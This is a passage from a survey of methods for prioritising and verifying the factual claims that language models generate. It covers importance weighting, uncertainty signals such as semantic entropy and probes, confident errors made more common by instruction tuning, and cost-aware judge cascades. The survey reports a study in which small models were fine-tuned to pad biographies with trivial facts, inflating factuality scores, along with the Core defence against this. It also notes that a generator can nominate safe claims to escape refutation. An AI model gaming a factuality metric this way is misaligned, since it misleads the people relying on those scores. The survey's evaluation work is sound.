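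MedFact's four criteria suit a politician's speech better than a model's answer. Popularity, public interest and timeliness all concern a large audience, but a model's answer often has one reader, who may act on it immediately. Suppose an answer tells a patient to take metoprolol twice a day when the prescription says once. That sentence isn't being debated online or connected to the news, so it scores low on those three criteria, and only the fourth, impact, gives a reason to check it. VeriScore's filter would probably have removed the sentence before this stage because it is an instruction.

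Public interest is also a poor guide to which citations need checking. Few members of the public care which paper a benchmark figure came from, but a researcher who trusts the citation has little reason to look further. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers written by AI research agents and found numbers credited to the wrong source. Selecting such claims for checking is not enough, since a language model acting as verifier accepted 19 of the 53 that could not be traced to their source.

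The importance of a claim in a model's answer is better judged against the question the user asked. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* to label each claim as vital, okay or less important for answering the query, regardless of whether it was true. For questions with a single answer, such as the number of planets in the solar system, responses averaged 22 claims, of which about four were vital. A publisher with 10 checks could cover all the vital claims in such a response and some of the others.

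They also showed that ordinary scores change little when a response contains the errors that matter most. For 6,733 queries, they had a model falsify the most important piece of information in a response and change as little else as possible. One altered response called Geronimo a leader of the Sioux instead of the Apache. FActScore's result fell by only about 5% to 7%, because one false claim out of 22 lowers a perfect score to 95%. If the score counted just four vital claims, one false claim would lower it to 75%.

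Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues propose, among other measures, flagging a response if any vital claim is unsupported. Like any rule that requires every claim to pass, this one raises the risk of false alarms, because a checker that wrongly rejects one claim flags the whole response. The risk is especially high for open-ended questions, where responses averaged about 11 vital claims.

*MAD-Fact* (2025) collects reference answers from several models and gives more weight to facts that more of the answers mention, instead of asking a model to judge importance. This still measures popularity, but among models rather than the public. A warning specific to one patient's kidney condition might appear in only one reference answer and so receive the lowest weight.

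### How trivial claims inflate a score

When every claim counts equally, a writer can raise the score by adding claims that nobody would dispute. The market report has 36 true claims out of 40, or 90%. Adding 40 truisms, such as "exports are goods and services sold abroad", would raise the score to 95% without correcting any of the four errors. It would also raise the chance that 10 random checks miss all four errors from 30% to 58%.

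In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed that models can learn this trick. They fine-tuned two small models to write biographies made of either trivial facts or repeated easy ones, and scored the results with and without their selection method, Core.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, trained on trivial facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
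| Mistral 7B, trained on repetition | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trained on trivial facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |

Without Core, output from GPT-2, a far weaker model, scored 28 points higher than the ordinary Mistral biographies despite containing almost no information. In another test, the researchers falsified about half of the supported claims in a set of biographies, then padded the biographies with trivial sentences. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals when Core was not used, but never when it was.

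Core works between splitting and checking. It starts from a list of statements that are true of nearly any subject in the domain, such as "this person exists" or "this person is famous". A small model estimates how probable each extracted claim is, given one of those statements, and the claim's weight is

w(c) = min over h of −log P(c | h)

where c is the claim and h ranges over the list. A claim that is certain given any of the statements has a weight of zero. One with a probability of 1 in 1,000 under its most favourable statement has a weight of 6.9, using natural logarithms. Core then picks the set of claims with the greatest total weight, on the condition that no chosen claim implies another. "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969" implies that he was a pilot, so only the fuller claim survives. A further condition requires a minimum share of the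 chosen claims to follow from the source text.

Core gives more weight to surprising claims, which aren't always the important ones. It would give a high weight to a person's unusual middle name and might give a low one to a standard dose that any doctor would expect, even though an error in the dose could do far more damage. Jiang and colleagues allow users to substitute other weights, but their tests of robustness use the surprise-based weights.

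Core may also discard useful material from honest text. When Huang, DeLucia and colleagues applied it to MedScore's claims, the average number of claims per answer fell from 13.6 to 8.2. In the hand-labelled sample, the number of valid claims fell from 28 to 19, while their share of the total barely changed, from 72% to 73%. Core is a good defence against padding, but on this small sample it was no better than chance at telling valid medical claims from invalid ones.

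### Claims on which an answer depends

Claim-Level Reliability Assessment (CLR) treats a claim as important if the answer would fail without it, so importance doesn't depend on the audience. In *Claim-Level Reliability Assessment for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed the method for problems with a single final answer and tested it on competition mathematics. It improves on majority voting, in which a model solves a problem many times and the most common answer is selected.

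In the first call, the model solves the problem and then lists M claims from its solution, normally five. The prompt asks for intermediate statements whose failure would strongly undermine the answer, and rules out claims that repeat the problem, the answer or one another. In the second call, the same model receives the problem and the claims, but not the reasoning or the final answer. It must treat each claim as suspicious and try to refute it, for instance by finding a counterexample, a calculation error or a conflict with another claim. The solution's score is the fraction of claims that survive, s, raised to the power M:

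r = s^M

If four of five claims survive, the score is 0.8^5, or about 0.33. If only three survive, it falls to 0.6^5, or about 0.08. CLR repeats both calls for K solutions, adds up the scores of the solutions that reach each answer, and picks the answer with the highest total.

The exponent means that a minority answer can win if its solutions keep a larger share of their claims. Suppose five solutions agree on a wrong answer and each keeps three of its five claims, while three solutions reach the right answer and each keeps four of five. A majority vote picks the wrong answer, as does adding up the plain fractions, by 3.0 to 2.4. With the exponent, the right answer wins by 0.98 to 0.39. Xu and colleagues describe the formula as a heuristic and do not treat the score as the probability that a solution is correct.

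They compared CLR on 32 solutions, which takes 64 calls, with a majority vote over 64 solutions. They tested both on four sets of difficult problems, including the 2025 Carnegie Mellon contest (CMIMC).

| Model | CMIMC 2025, majority vote | CMIMC 2025, CLR | Change in accuracy, all four sets | Change in tokens, all four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 68.8% | 80.6% | +7.1 to +12.1 points | +22% to +48% |
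| GPT-OSS-20B | 77.5% | 82.2% | −0.4 to +4.7 points | −40% to −36% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 95.0% | 97.5% | 0 to +2.6 points | −15% to −0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 75.0% | 80.0% | +0.4 to +5.0 points | −24% to −22% |

Gemma had the largest gains but used more compute, so the comparison is not like-for-like. The GPT-OSS results are more persuasive because those models mostly gained accuracy while generating fewer tokens. On CMIMC, the 20-billion-parameter model used about 583,000 tokens per problem instead of 926,000.

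The improvement came from trying to refute the claims. Asking GPT-OSS-20B for claims lowered the accuracy of its single solutions by 0.7 to 4.6 points. Weighting the same 32 solutions by their claims that survived refutation raised accuracy by 4.5 to 7.0 points over an unweighted vote.

With one claim per solution (M = 1), GPT-OSS-20B did no better than the 64-solution majority vote on any of the four sets, though it used only a little over half the tokens. Three claims raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points on every set. Five raised it by a further 0.3 to 3.8 points on three sets and lowered it by 1.1 points on the other. Using three or five claims took 14% to 18% more tokens than using one. Because M is also the exponent, the experiment can't separate the benefit of examining more claims from that of a harsher penalty.

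Xu and colleagues also measured, again with GPT-OSS-20B, how often CLR picked the right answer when the majority was wrong but at least one solution was right. The rate averaged about 37% over 16 combinations of problem set and number of solutions, ranging from 16% to 48%. Pooling all 1,153 cases gives 33%, because the hardest problem set supplied many cases and had low rates. The measure leaves out any correct majorities that CLR overturned, and CLR cannot recover an answer that no solution reached.

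The main weakness is that the generator chooses which of its own claims are checked. A model that has missed a special case is unlikely to list "there are no other cases" among its five claims, and the second call doesn't receive the reasoning that might reveal the gap. A solution that lists five safe, true claims gets the full weight of 1 even if its answer is wrong. Padding exploits the same loophole in factuality scores. The prompt forbids trivial claims, but no later step enforces the rule. Missing or unreadable verdicts also count as survival, so a badly formatted check can raise a solution's score.

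CLR left about two-thirds of the recoverable failures uncorrected. In some, the faulty step may not have been among the nominated claims, and in others, the model may have examined the faulty claim and accepted it. The experiments don't distinguish between these cases. Having a different model nominate claims from the same solutions would help show how many failures go uncorrected because of the generator's choice of claims.

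## Ranking claims by signs that they are wrong

Even after removing opinions and trivia, the publisher may have more claims than its 10 checks can cover. It then needs to estimate which claims are likely to be false before it searches for evidence. Most methods base this estimate on the generator's confidence, which they assume is lower for details it made up than for details it learned from many documents. They differ in how they measure that confidence.

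| Signal | What it measures | Access needed | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | How likely the model rated the words it wrote | Probability of each chosen word | Almost none |
| Claim-Conditioned Probability | How likely it rated this content compared with conflicting content | Probabilities of about ten alternatives per word | A small model compares the alternatives |
| Asking whether the claim is true | The probability it gives to "true" | A second query, with probabilities | One more pass per claim |
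| Semantic entropy | How much repeated answers differ in meaning | Text only | About ten more answers per claim |
| Probe | Patterns in the model's internal activity | The model's weights, and labelled answers for training | Little, once trained |

A company that runs an open model can use all five signals. A customer of a closed model usually sees the text and at most a few probabilities, so they can't use probes on that model, and the second signal is weaker.

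### Probabilities of words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The simplest score for a claim multiplies the probabilities of its tokens and subtracts the result from one. A high score means the model gave the claim a low probability.

A word can be improbable for reasons unrelated to truth. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) separates three kinds of uncertainty. Suppose the generator has written "In 2025, exports rose" and gives these probabilities to what comes next: "12%" 0.40, "twelve per cent" 0.10, "7%" 0.20 and "sharply" 0.30. The choice between "12%" and "twelve per cent" concerns wording, and the choice between "12%" and "sharply" concerns which claim to make, a figure or a description.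 Only the choice between "12%" and "7%" concerns the fact.

Claim-Conditioned Probability (CCP) keeps only the last kind. It takes the ten most likely alternatives for each word, puts each into the text in turn, and has a small model judge whether the new version entails the original, contradicts it or does neither. Then, for each word,

CCP(word) = P(alternatives that entail the original) / P(alternatives that entail or contradict it)

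The chosen word counts among the alternatives that entail the original. In the example, CCP is (0.40 + 0.10) / (0.40 + 0.10 + 0.20), or 0.71, whereas the plain probability of "12%" is 0.40. "Sharply" drops out of the calculation because it neither entails nor contradicts the figure. The uncertainty of a whole claim C is

CCP(C) = 1 − ∏ CCP(word), over the words in C

with function words such as "the" counted as 1.

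Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP on biographies. On 100 hand-labelled claims by Vicuna 13B, a now very old open model, CCP had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.67 for plain probability and 0.72 for FActScore, which looks claims up in Wikipedia. On claims by GPT-3.5, CCP scored only 0.58 with automatic labels, possibly because OpenAI's interface returned only five alternatives per word.

Scores of this kind are also hard to apply to decomposed claims, because a word that the splitter added to make a claim stand alone has no probability in the original text. For Vicuna, about 5% of the extracted claims could not be matched to the words the model had written.

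### Asking, sampling and probing

A system can also prompt the generator to check the claim. The prompt usually contains the question, the proposed answer, and the options "true" and "false", and the system uses the probability of "true" as the score. On Fadeeva and colleagues' English biographies, this score had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.61, not far above guessing. It did better on short trivia answers in later tests.

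Semantic entropy needs no probabilities at all in its simplest form. The system asks the same question several times with some randomness in the wording, and puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other. It then computes the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If the generator is asked ten times how much exports rose, and answers 12% six times, 7% three times and 9% once, the entropy with natural logarithms is

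0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.90

If all ten answers agree, p is 1, so its logarithm and the entropy are both 0. Ten different answers would give an entropy of 2.30. Some versions weight the groups by the model's probabilities, or average the logarithms across groups instead, but unanimous answers still count as certain. The formula does not depend on whether the shared answer is correct.

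Sampling is harder to apply to long texts. A generator that rewrites the market report ten times will make different claims each time, so the system has to turn each claim into a question and sample answers to it. With 40 claims and ten samples per claim, the system has to generate 400 extra answers and then compare them.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes while producing each token. Researchers train it on answers labelled right or wrong. The probe takes little compute to run and is usually the most accurate of the five, but it requires access to the model's weights and is less accurate on subjects outside its training data.

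### Results at claim level

Most tests of these signals score short answers to single questions, but a publisher has to rank the claims inside a text. *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark for this task. Four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters answered factual questions in English, French, Spanish and German. A program split the 4,873 answers into 20,751 claims, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 labelled each claim using the relevant Wikipedia page.

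| Method | AUROC | Running time, relative to writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| CCP | 0.772 | 124% |
| SAR, which gives more weight to words that carry the meaning | 0.746 | 22% |
| Token entropy | 0.737 | 0.5% |
| Token likelihood | 0.732 | 0.5% |

CCP took about as much computation as writing the answer again, and scored four points higher than a method that needs almost no extra computation. The overhead depends a lot on the set-up, since Fadeeva and colleagues had measured only 8%.

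CCP caught 48% of the false claims when its cut-off was set to wrongly flag 10% of the true ones. If those rates held for the market report, it would flag about two of the four false claims and three or four of the 36 true ones. Checking those five or six flagged claims would reach about two errors, while checking ten claims at random would reach one on average. Even a mediocre ranking is therefore useful when only a few claims can be checked, although this one would leave about half the errors unflagged.

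The benchmark may be easier than real work in some ways. Dentan and colleagues kept only answers on which the two labelling models agreed about every claim, which removed 39% of the claims, including many ambiguous ones. Their claims are also fragments of about five tokens each, cut at punctuation and common words so that every fragment maps exactly onto the generator's tokens. The models that wrote the answers were also often wrong, with at least one false claim in 60% of the answers.

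CCP also ranks claims poorly at the top of the list, which is the only part that gets checked when the budget is small. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) replaces CCP's comparison model with word statistics. Its method, KTC, counts which tokens appear next to each candidate token in Wikipedia. It treats tokens that tend to have the same neighbours, such as "699" and "499", as contradictory because one can replace the other in a sentence, and it treats a choice between tokens with different neighbours, such as "an" and "the", as a matter of phrasing.

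KTC then combines these contradictions with the candidates' probabilities in a matrix and computes the entropy of the matrix's eigenvalues. The result equals the ordinary entropy of the probabilities if all the candidates contradict one another, and falls towards zero if none do. A high score therefore requires several likely candidates that conflict.

On 698 hand-labelled answers from 16 mostly older open models, KTC's average precision was 78% over the part of the ranking that contains the first fifth of the errors, compared with 69% for CCP. KTC added 5.6% to the generation time without a graphics processor, while CCP added 46% with one to reach a similar AUROC. At its best, CCP still had the higher AUROC overall. KTC is probably the better choice for a publisher that can check only a few claims, because its advantage is among the claims that would be checked first. Both methods look for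 uncertainty between conflicting words, so they can miss the errors that involve none.

### Errors that a model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested the signals separately on errors that vary across samples and errors that do not. They took a model's most likely answer to each question and sampled 15 more. If the first answer was wrong and all 15 samples matched it in meaning, they called it a self-consistent error. If any sample differed, they called the error inconsistent. They then built a test set for each kind of error, with the same number of errors and the same number of correct answers in both sets. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions.

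| Signal | Errors that varied | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking whether the answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on trivia questions | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on science questions | 0.92 | 0.79 |

On self-consistent errors, semantic entropy fell from the best of the signals that need no training to close to or worse than guessing. Its AUROC ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 across four models and two datasets. It can fall below 0.5 because some correct answers vary from sample to sample and so get higher entropy than the repeated errors. A checker following the ranking would then check those correct answers first.

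This failure is partly built into the experiment. Tan and colleagues selected the errors for their agreement, so a measure of disagreement could hardly detect them. The other rows are more informative because the definition did not require those scores to fall. Token probability lost 19 points, and a probe with direct access to the hidden states lost 13 even when it was trained on the same kind of question. In the generator's internals, a repeated error looks much more like a correct answer than an ordinary error does.

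How much this matters depends on how common self-consistent errors are. Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

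A single AUROC can hide the change. When both kinds of error are compared with the same correct answers, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by the number of errors of that kind. With the figures for semantic entropy above, it would be 0.84 if a tenth of the errors were self-consistent, 0.67 if half were, and 0.57 if three-quarters were. A developer who replaced a small generator with a larger one could thus see the ranking get worse even though it handles each kind of error as well as before.

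*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) describes a related group of errors that a model makes however the question is phrased, and argues that measuring uncertainty cannot deal with them. It suggests filtering the training data or checking against outside knowledge. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) re-tested 14 detection methods on two models and concluded that the methods mostly measure the uncertainty a model expresses.

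### How training makes errors confident

The training that turns a base model, a raw text predictor, into an assistant seems to be part of the cause. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 factual questions to the base and instruction-tuned versions of five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They counted an error as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95.

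The base models made 38 to 104 confident errors each, while their instruction-tuned versions made 560 to 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many for the same model. The share of answers in this most confident band that were wrong rose from 3–4% to 10–26%. Chat formatting explained some of the increase, but without it the tuned models still made at least four times as many confident errors as the base models.

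When Huang and colleagues drew ten more answers to the questions behind these confident errors, 68.4% of the errors came back identically each time. High probability and repetition therefore overlap heavily, but they are not the same. The paper also reports that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 on base models to 0.51 on tuned ones. If those figures cover all answers, less confident errors must also have become more repetitive, because by the paper's counts confident errors made up only 5% to 16% of the tuned models' errors, too few to explain the whole drop.

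The same study looked for signs of error inside the network by reading off the model's preferred token at each layer. The preferred token changed across layers in nearly the same way for confident errors and confident correct answers, settling on the final token only in roughly the last 15% of layers. This method is cruder than a trained probe, which did find some signal in Tan and colleagues' experiment.

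### A probe on a second model

Tan and colleagues' remedy is based on the observation that different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. A second model might therefore react differently to a wrong answer even when the generator's own hidden states contain little sign that it is wrong.

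The method passes the question and the generator's answer through the second model, without asking that model to write anything, and trains a probe on the resulting hidden states. It then combines the two probes:

score = (1 − λ) × generator's probe + λ × second model's probe

where λ is between 0 and 1, and the researchers choose the value that works best on held-out answers. On the science questions, this raised the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. For the probe trained on trivia questions, it rose from 0.73 to 0.83. The gap between the two kinds of error shrank but did not close.

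It is less clear that difference between the models is what helps. Tan and colleagues tried four second models on self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B.

| Second model | λ chosen | AUROC, both probes combined |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.825 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.25 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.50 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.869 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.85 | 0.879 |

A model's size mattered more than its family. A small model from another family added two points, while a large model from the same family added four. For Qwen2.5-72B the best λ was 1, so the generator's own probe contributed nothing. This may be because the large model encodes more of the correct answers. If so, the gain would shrink when the generator is among the strongest models, since no larger model would be available to read its answers.

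The approach still has the practical advantage that it can work on text from closed models. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trained probes to find made-up names and other entities in long texts. A probe on one model worked almost as well on another model's text as that model's own probe, with a typical AUROC difference of 0.02 to 0.04. A publisher that buys its text from a closed model could therefore run an open model over it and probe the open model's hidden states. The study also found that every probe performed worse on text from larger models, which fits the concern about strong generators.

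The 9.6% figure comes from one pair of models on short science or trivia questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports confident errors that recurred across providers.

### Certain errors on questions a model can answer

Two papers from overlapping teams show that mistaken beliefs, such as a misconception that appears often in the training data, only partly explain confident errors. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) and *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) looked for errors on questions that a model demonstrably could answer.

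Both papers use the same three steps. First, the researchers ask a question six times in a plain format and keep it only if the model is right every time. Next, they ask it again with a different introduction, such as one written in the voice of a child with a school project, and look for wrong answers. Finally, they measure how certain the model was, using the probability of the first token, its margin over the second most likely token, or semantic entropy. In *HACK*, Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal in the plain format. When told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate", it named the Arctic fox.

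In *HACK*, the changed introduction produced errors on 3% to 14% of the questions the models had answered correctly six times out of six. Between 9% and 43% of these errors were highly certain, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* reports a similar range, 10% to 40%. Multiplying the two *HACK* ranges suggests that highly certain errors affect at most about 6% of the questions these models can answer, and often much less. These errors are a small share of answers, but a ranking by uncertainty would put nearly all of them near the bottom.

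Whether an answer counts as "highly certain" depends on a cut-off. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* set its cut-off to make high-certainty errors hard to find, using the value that best separated right from wrong answers in samples with equal numbers of each. The high-certainty errors were also too consistent to be noise. When Llama answered trivia questions under two different introductions, the two sets of high-certainty errors overlapped by 27% (shared errors divided by all errors in either set), while randomly chosen sets of its errors overlapped by less than 4%.

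Here too, instruction tuning made matters worse, raising the probabilities that a Mistral model assigned to its errors. About a fifth of the base model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while a fifth of the tuned version's had one of at least 0.9. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model assigned its errors probabilities as high as the 9-billion-parameter model did, or slightly higher.

When Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues used the signals to decide when a model should decline to answer, methods based on certainty did well on errors in general but poorly on errors the model made with high certainty. An ordinary probe's performance dropped much less on these errors, and raising their share of its training data to 65% improved its results on them by a few points. This agrees with Tan and colleagues' table, where the probes also lost accuracy but remained the best signals available. The errors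 that models made despite knowing the answer overlapped little between models, which gives some further support to using a second model.

### Reasoning models and newer systems

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, released between 2023 and 2025. Most of them answered without first writing the long chains of reasoning that current models produce. It is unclear whether reasoning changes the pattern, or whether the much stronger commercial models still show it.

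*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compares answers given with and without reasoning by two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Both models let users switch reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Althoubi drew eight answers to each of 1,171 problems and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem match. If six answers are wrong, four giving one value and two another, the chance that two of them match is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5), or 0.47.

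Reasoning raised the chance in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger one. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, and the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were correct fell from 37% to 14%. In Tan and colleagues' data, larger models likewise made fewer errors overall but repeated the remaining ones more often.

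Token probability was also unreliable because, for the 8-billion-parameter model, a higher probability for the final answer was associated with correct answers when reasoning was off and with wrong answers when it was on. A developer who tuned a ranking with reasoning off and then turned reasoning on could end up checking the answers least likely to be wrong first. Testing the direction of this association on a few hundred labelled answers would catch the problem.

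There is less evidence for commercial models, because outsiders can't read their hidden states. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* looked at difficult science questions on which at least 80% of a model's repeated answers agreed. The most consistent model in the study, which Althoubi identifies as GPT-4.1, was wrong on 48% of them. This figure is approximate, because some of the agreement came from the model favouring certain positions in the list of options, and because the answers came from students' separate runs without a record of the exact model version.

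*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a law-school admission test five times each. GPT-5 and Gemini each missed two of the 77 questions on the official test, and a majority vote over five answers corrected neither model's errors. The paper concludes that such models' errors are hard to correct by sampling. On its larger set of practice questions, however, GPT-5 got 97.3% of 1,037 questions right on its first attempt, which leaves about 28 errors, and the vote corrected 18 of them. GPT-5's answers therefore varied on most of the questions it first got wrong, and semantic entropy could have detected that variation. It would probably have missed the ten or so errors that the vote did not correct.

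A ranking also needs enough variation to separate one claim from the next. In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), each model answered the same 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu 30 times. The average similarity between answers was 0.93 for GPT-5 and 0.97 for Gemini, on a scale from 0 to 1. The study compared whole answers by their embeddings, which can miss a difference in one important fact. It did not test how often the answers were wrong, so it doesn't show whether the little variation there was occurred where the answers were wrong.

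## Spending a limited checking budget

Once claims are ranked by risk, the publisher still has to decide how far down the list to check. That depends on what each check costs and how much loss it is likely to prevent.

### When a check is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that a claim is wrong and L the loss if a wrong claim reaches readers. A check uses an amount c of the budget, detects an error with probability d, and rejects a true claim with probability f. Each false alarm does harm H, for instance by wasting an expert's time.

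If the publisher skips the check, its expected loss is pL. If it runs the check, it pays c, still loses L when the claim is wrong and the check misses the error, and loses H when the claim is right and the check rejects it. Checking is the better choice when

c + p(1 − d)L + (1 − p)fH < pL

which simplifies to

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·H

The left side is the loss that the check prevents on average. The right side is what the check costs, including false alarms. The two sides are equal when

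p = (c + fH) / (dL + fH)

Suppose L is $50, d is 0.8, f is 0.1 and H is $5, and the check costs $0.50, about a minute's work at $30 an hour. The threshold is then 1.00 / 40.50, or about 2.5%, and the publisher should check any claim more likely than that to be wrong. Half of the $1.00 comes from false alarms, so even if the check were free, the threshold would be 1.2%, and the publisher would still do better not to check the safest claims.

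In practice the publisher has only an estimate of p, often based on the generator's confidence. Suppose the estimate for a confidently worded claim is 1%. At that rate, a check would prevent an average loss of $0.40 and cost about $1.00, so the publisher skips it. But if the generator is often confidently wrong about this kind of claim, the true p might be 20%, and the check would have prevented an average loss of $8.00 for about $0.90. Skipping 100 such claims costs $1,000 in published errors, while checking them all would cost $290: $50 for the checks, $200 for the four errors they miss and $40 for eight false alarms. The publisher can't easily notice the mistake, because skipping a claim produces no evidence about whether it was wrong.

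When more claims pass the threshold than the budget covers, the publisher should start with those that offer the largest net benefit per dollar:

(p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·H) / c

Suppose a press release's date has a 20% chance of being wrong and an error would cost $10, while a tariff rate has a 5% chance of being wrong and an error would cost $500. The net benefit of the same check is $1.20 for the date and about $19.50 for the tariff rate. The tariff rate should therefore come first, even though it is only a quarter as likely to be wrong.

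This rule treats claims one at a time. A publisher deciding whether to release a whole document also needs a good chance of discovering whether it contains any errors. Bańka and Chudziak recommend increasing the number of checks with the number of claims, or limiting the length of the text. By their formula, a publisher that picks claims at random must check 21 of the market report's 40 claims to have a 95% chance of selecting at least one of the four errors. If the report had 80 claims and the same four errors, the publisher would have to check 42.

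The cost of a check also varies widely. In their work on VEX-Bench, Huang and colleagues estimated that an agent with web search spent about 18 cents checking an article that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written for 1.4 cents. Web searches made up roughly two-thirds of the checking cost on average. With the cheapest generators, checking an article cost more than 100 times as much as writing it. Comparing a claim with a document already in hand can cost less than a cent. *Epistemic Throughput* (2026) points out that reading is limited too, since retrieval can easily return many plausible sources but a checker can read and compare only a few of them.

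### Escalating when a cheap checker is unsure

A cascade has two checkers, and the second uses more of the budget per claim. It runs the first checker on every claim and keeps the verdict if that checker's confidence reaches a threshold. The other claims go to the second checker, whose verdict replaces the first. The check-or-skip rule still applies, but p is now the chance that the first verdict is wrong.

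Two 2026 studies built cascades from the same two models. The cheaper one was Jev, a commercial "decision model" from TypeSafe that picks an answer from a fixed list and gives a probability for each option, but writes no text. The other was GPT-6 Astra, a reasoning model from OpenAI, which cost 187 times as much per judgement in one study and 277 times as much in the other.

In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), the models chose the better of two answers to a prompt. Jev judged each pair in both orders, and the cascade kept its verdict if the probability averaged over the two orders was at least 0.9, a threshold set in advance using other pairs. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026), the task was to judge whether a document supported a claim. The paper used 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark on which Hobbs and Hinson tested their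 checker, and chose each claim's threshold using other claims.

| | Which answer is better? | Does the document support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,610 pairs | 495 claims |
| Jev alone | 90.9% | 73.3% |
| GPT-6 alone | 92.5% | 73.8% |
| Cascade | 93.4% | 74.1% |
| Cascade minus GPT-6, 95% interval | +0.2 to +1.7 points | −3.9 to +4.2 points |
| Share escalated | 31.5% | 29.9% |
| Cost relative to GPT-6 alone | 41% | 33% |

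The score for pairs is plain accuracy. The score for claims is balanced accuracy, which weights supported and unsupported claims equally within each of 11 datasets, averaged across the datasets. A cascade can outscore its stronger model because its two models make different mistakes. On the easier of the two preference benchmarks, Jev was right on 60 pairs that GPT-6 got wrong, and GPT-6 was right on 54 that Jev got wrong.

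Both studies also escalated items at random, to test whether Jev's confidence was a useful guide. In a separate analysis of 4,850 judgements, Li and colleagues found that the cascade scored 90.2% and random escalation at the same cost scored 89.0%. Do Rosario and Atef found that escalating 31% of claims at random scored 73.4% and cost $2.81 per thousand claims, while GPT-6 scored 73.8% and cost $8.93. They could not distinguish the two scores statistically. They concluded that the saving came from how many claims the cascade escalated, not which ones.

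The two results conflict less than they seem to. Do Rosario and Atef also found that confidence beat random escalation at all six budgets they tried, by 0.7 to 2.5 points, a range that includes Li and colleagues' 1.2 points. But their study was smaller, and most of these gains could not be distinguished from noise. One of its datasets has only four unsupported claims, so changing the verdict on one of them moves the overall score by 1.1 points, about twice the gap between Jev and GPT-6. The score also depends heavily on the sample. Hobbs and Hinson list Jev's published score on the benchmark's full test set as 78.7%, more than five points higher than its score on this sample.

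The random control was also unlikely to fail on these claims, because Jev and GPT-6 scored within a point of each other and any random mixture of their verdicts should score about the same as either. Escalating by confidence can help more when the costlier model is clearly better. Li and colleagues' pairs included 270 hard problems in reasoning, mathematics, coding and specialist knowledge, on which Jev scored 81.3% and GPT-6 scored 93.0%. Escalating a random 65% of them should score about 89%. The cascade escalated the same share by confidence and scored 92.2%.

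The tasks also differ in how many errors the two models share, and a cascade can't correct an error that both make. GPT-6 misjudged 66 of the 100 claims that Jev got wrong. On the full set of 350 hard problems, it misjudged only 15 of the 75 that Jev got wrong. Some of the 66 shared errors on the claims may be mistakes in the labels. Li and colleagues re-examined 26 factual answers that both models had apparently misjudged on another benchmark, and found that the evidence did not support 24 of the labels.

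Jev's confidence was also a weaker guide to whether its verdicts were right on the claims than on ordinary preference pairs. Its probabilities separated right verdicts from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.72 on the claims, compared with 0.88 on the preference pairs. They separated supported from unsupported claims with an AUROC of 0.87, but a cascade depends on separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

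CustomGPT.ai, whose product includes claim verification, employs do Rosario and Atef, who disclose a commercial interest in cheap checking. Their finding about random escalation doesn't obviously serve that interest, and they released their predictions and code. Li and colleagues are at Carnegie Mellon University and received API credits from OpenAI.

### What the saving costs in missed errors

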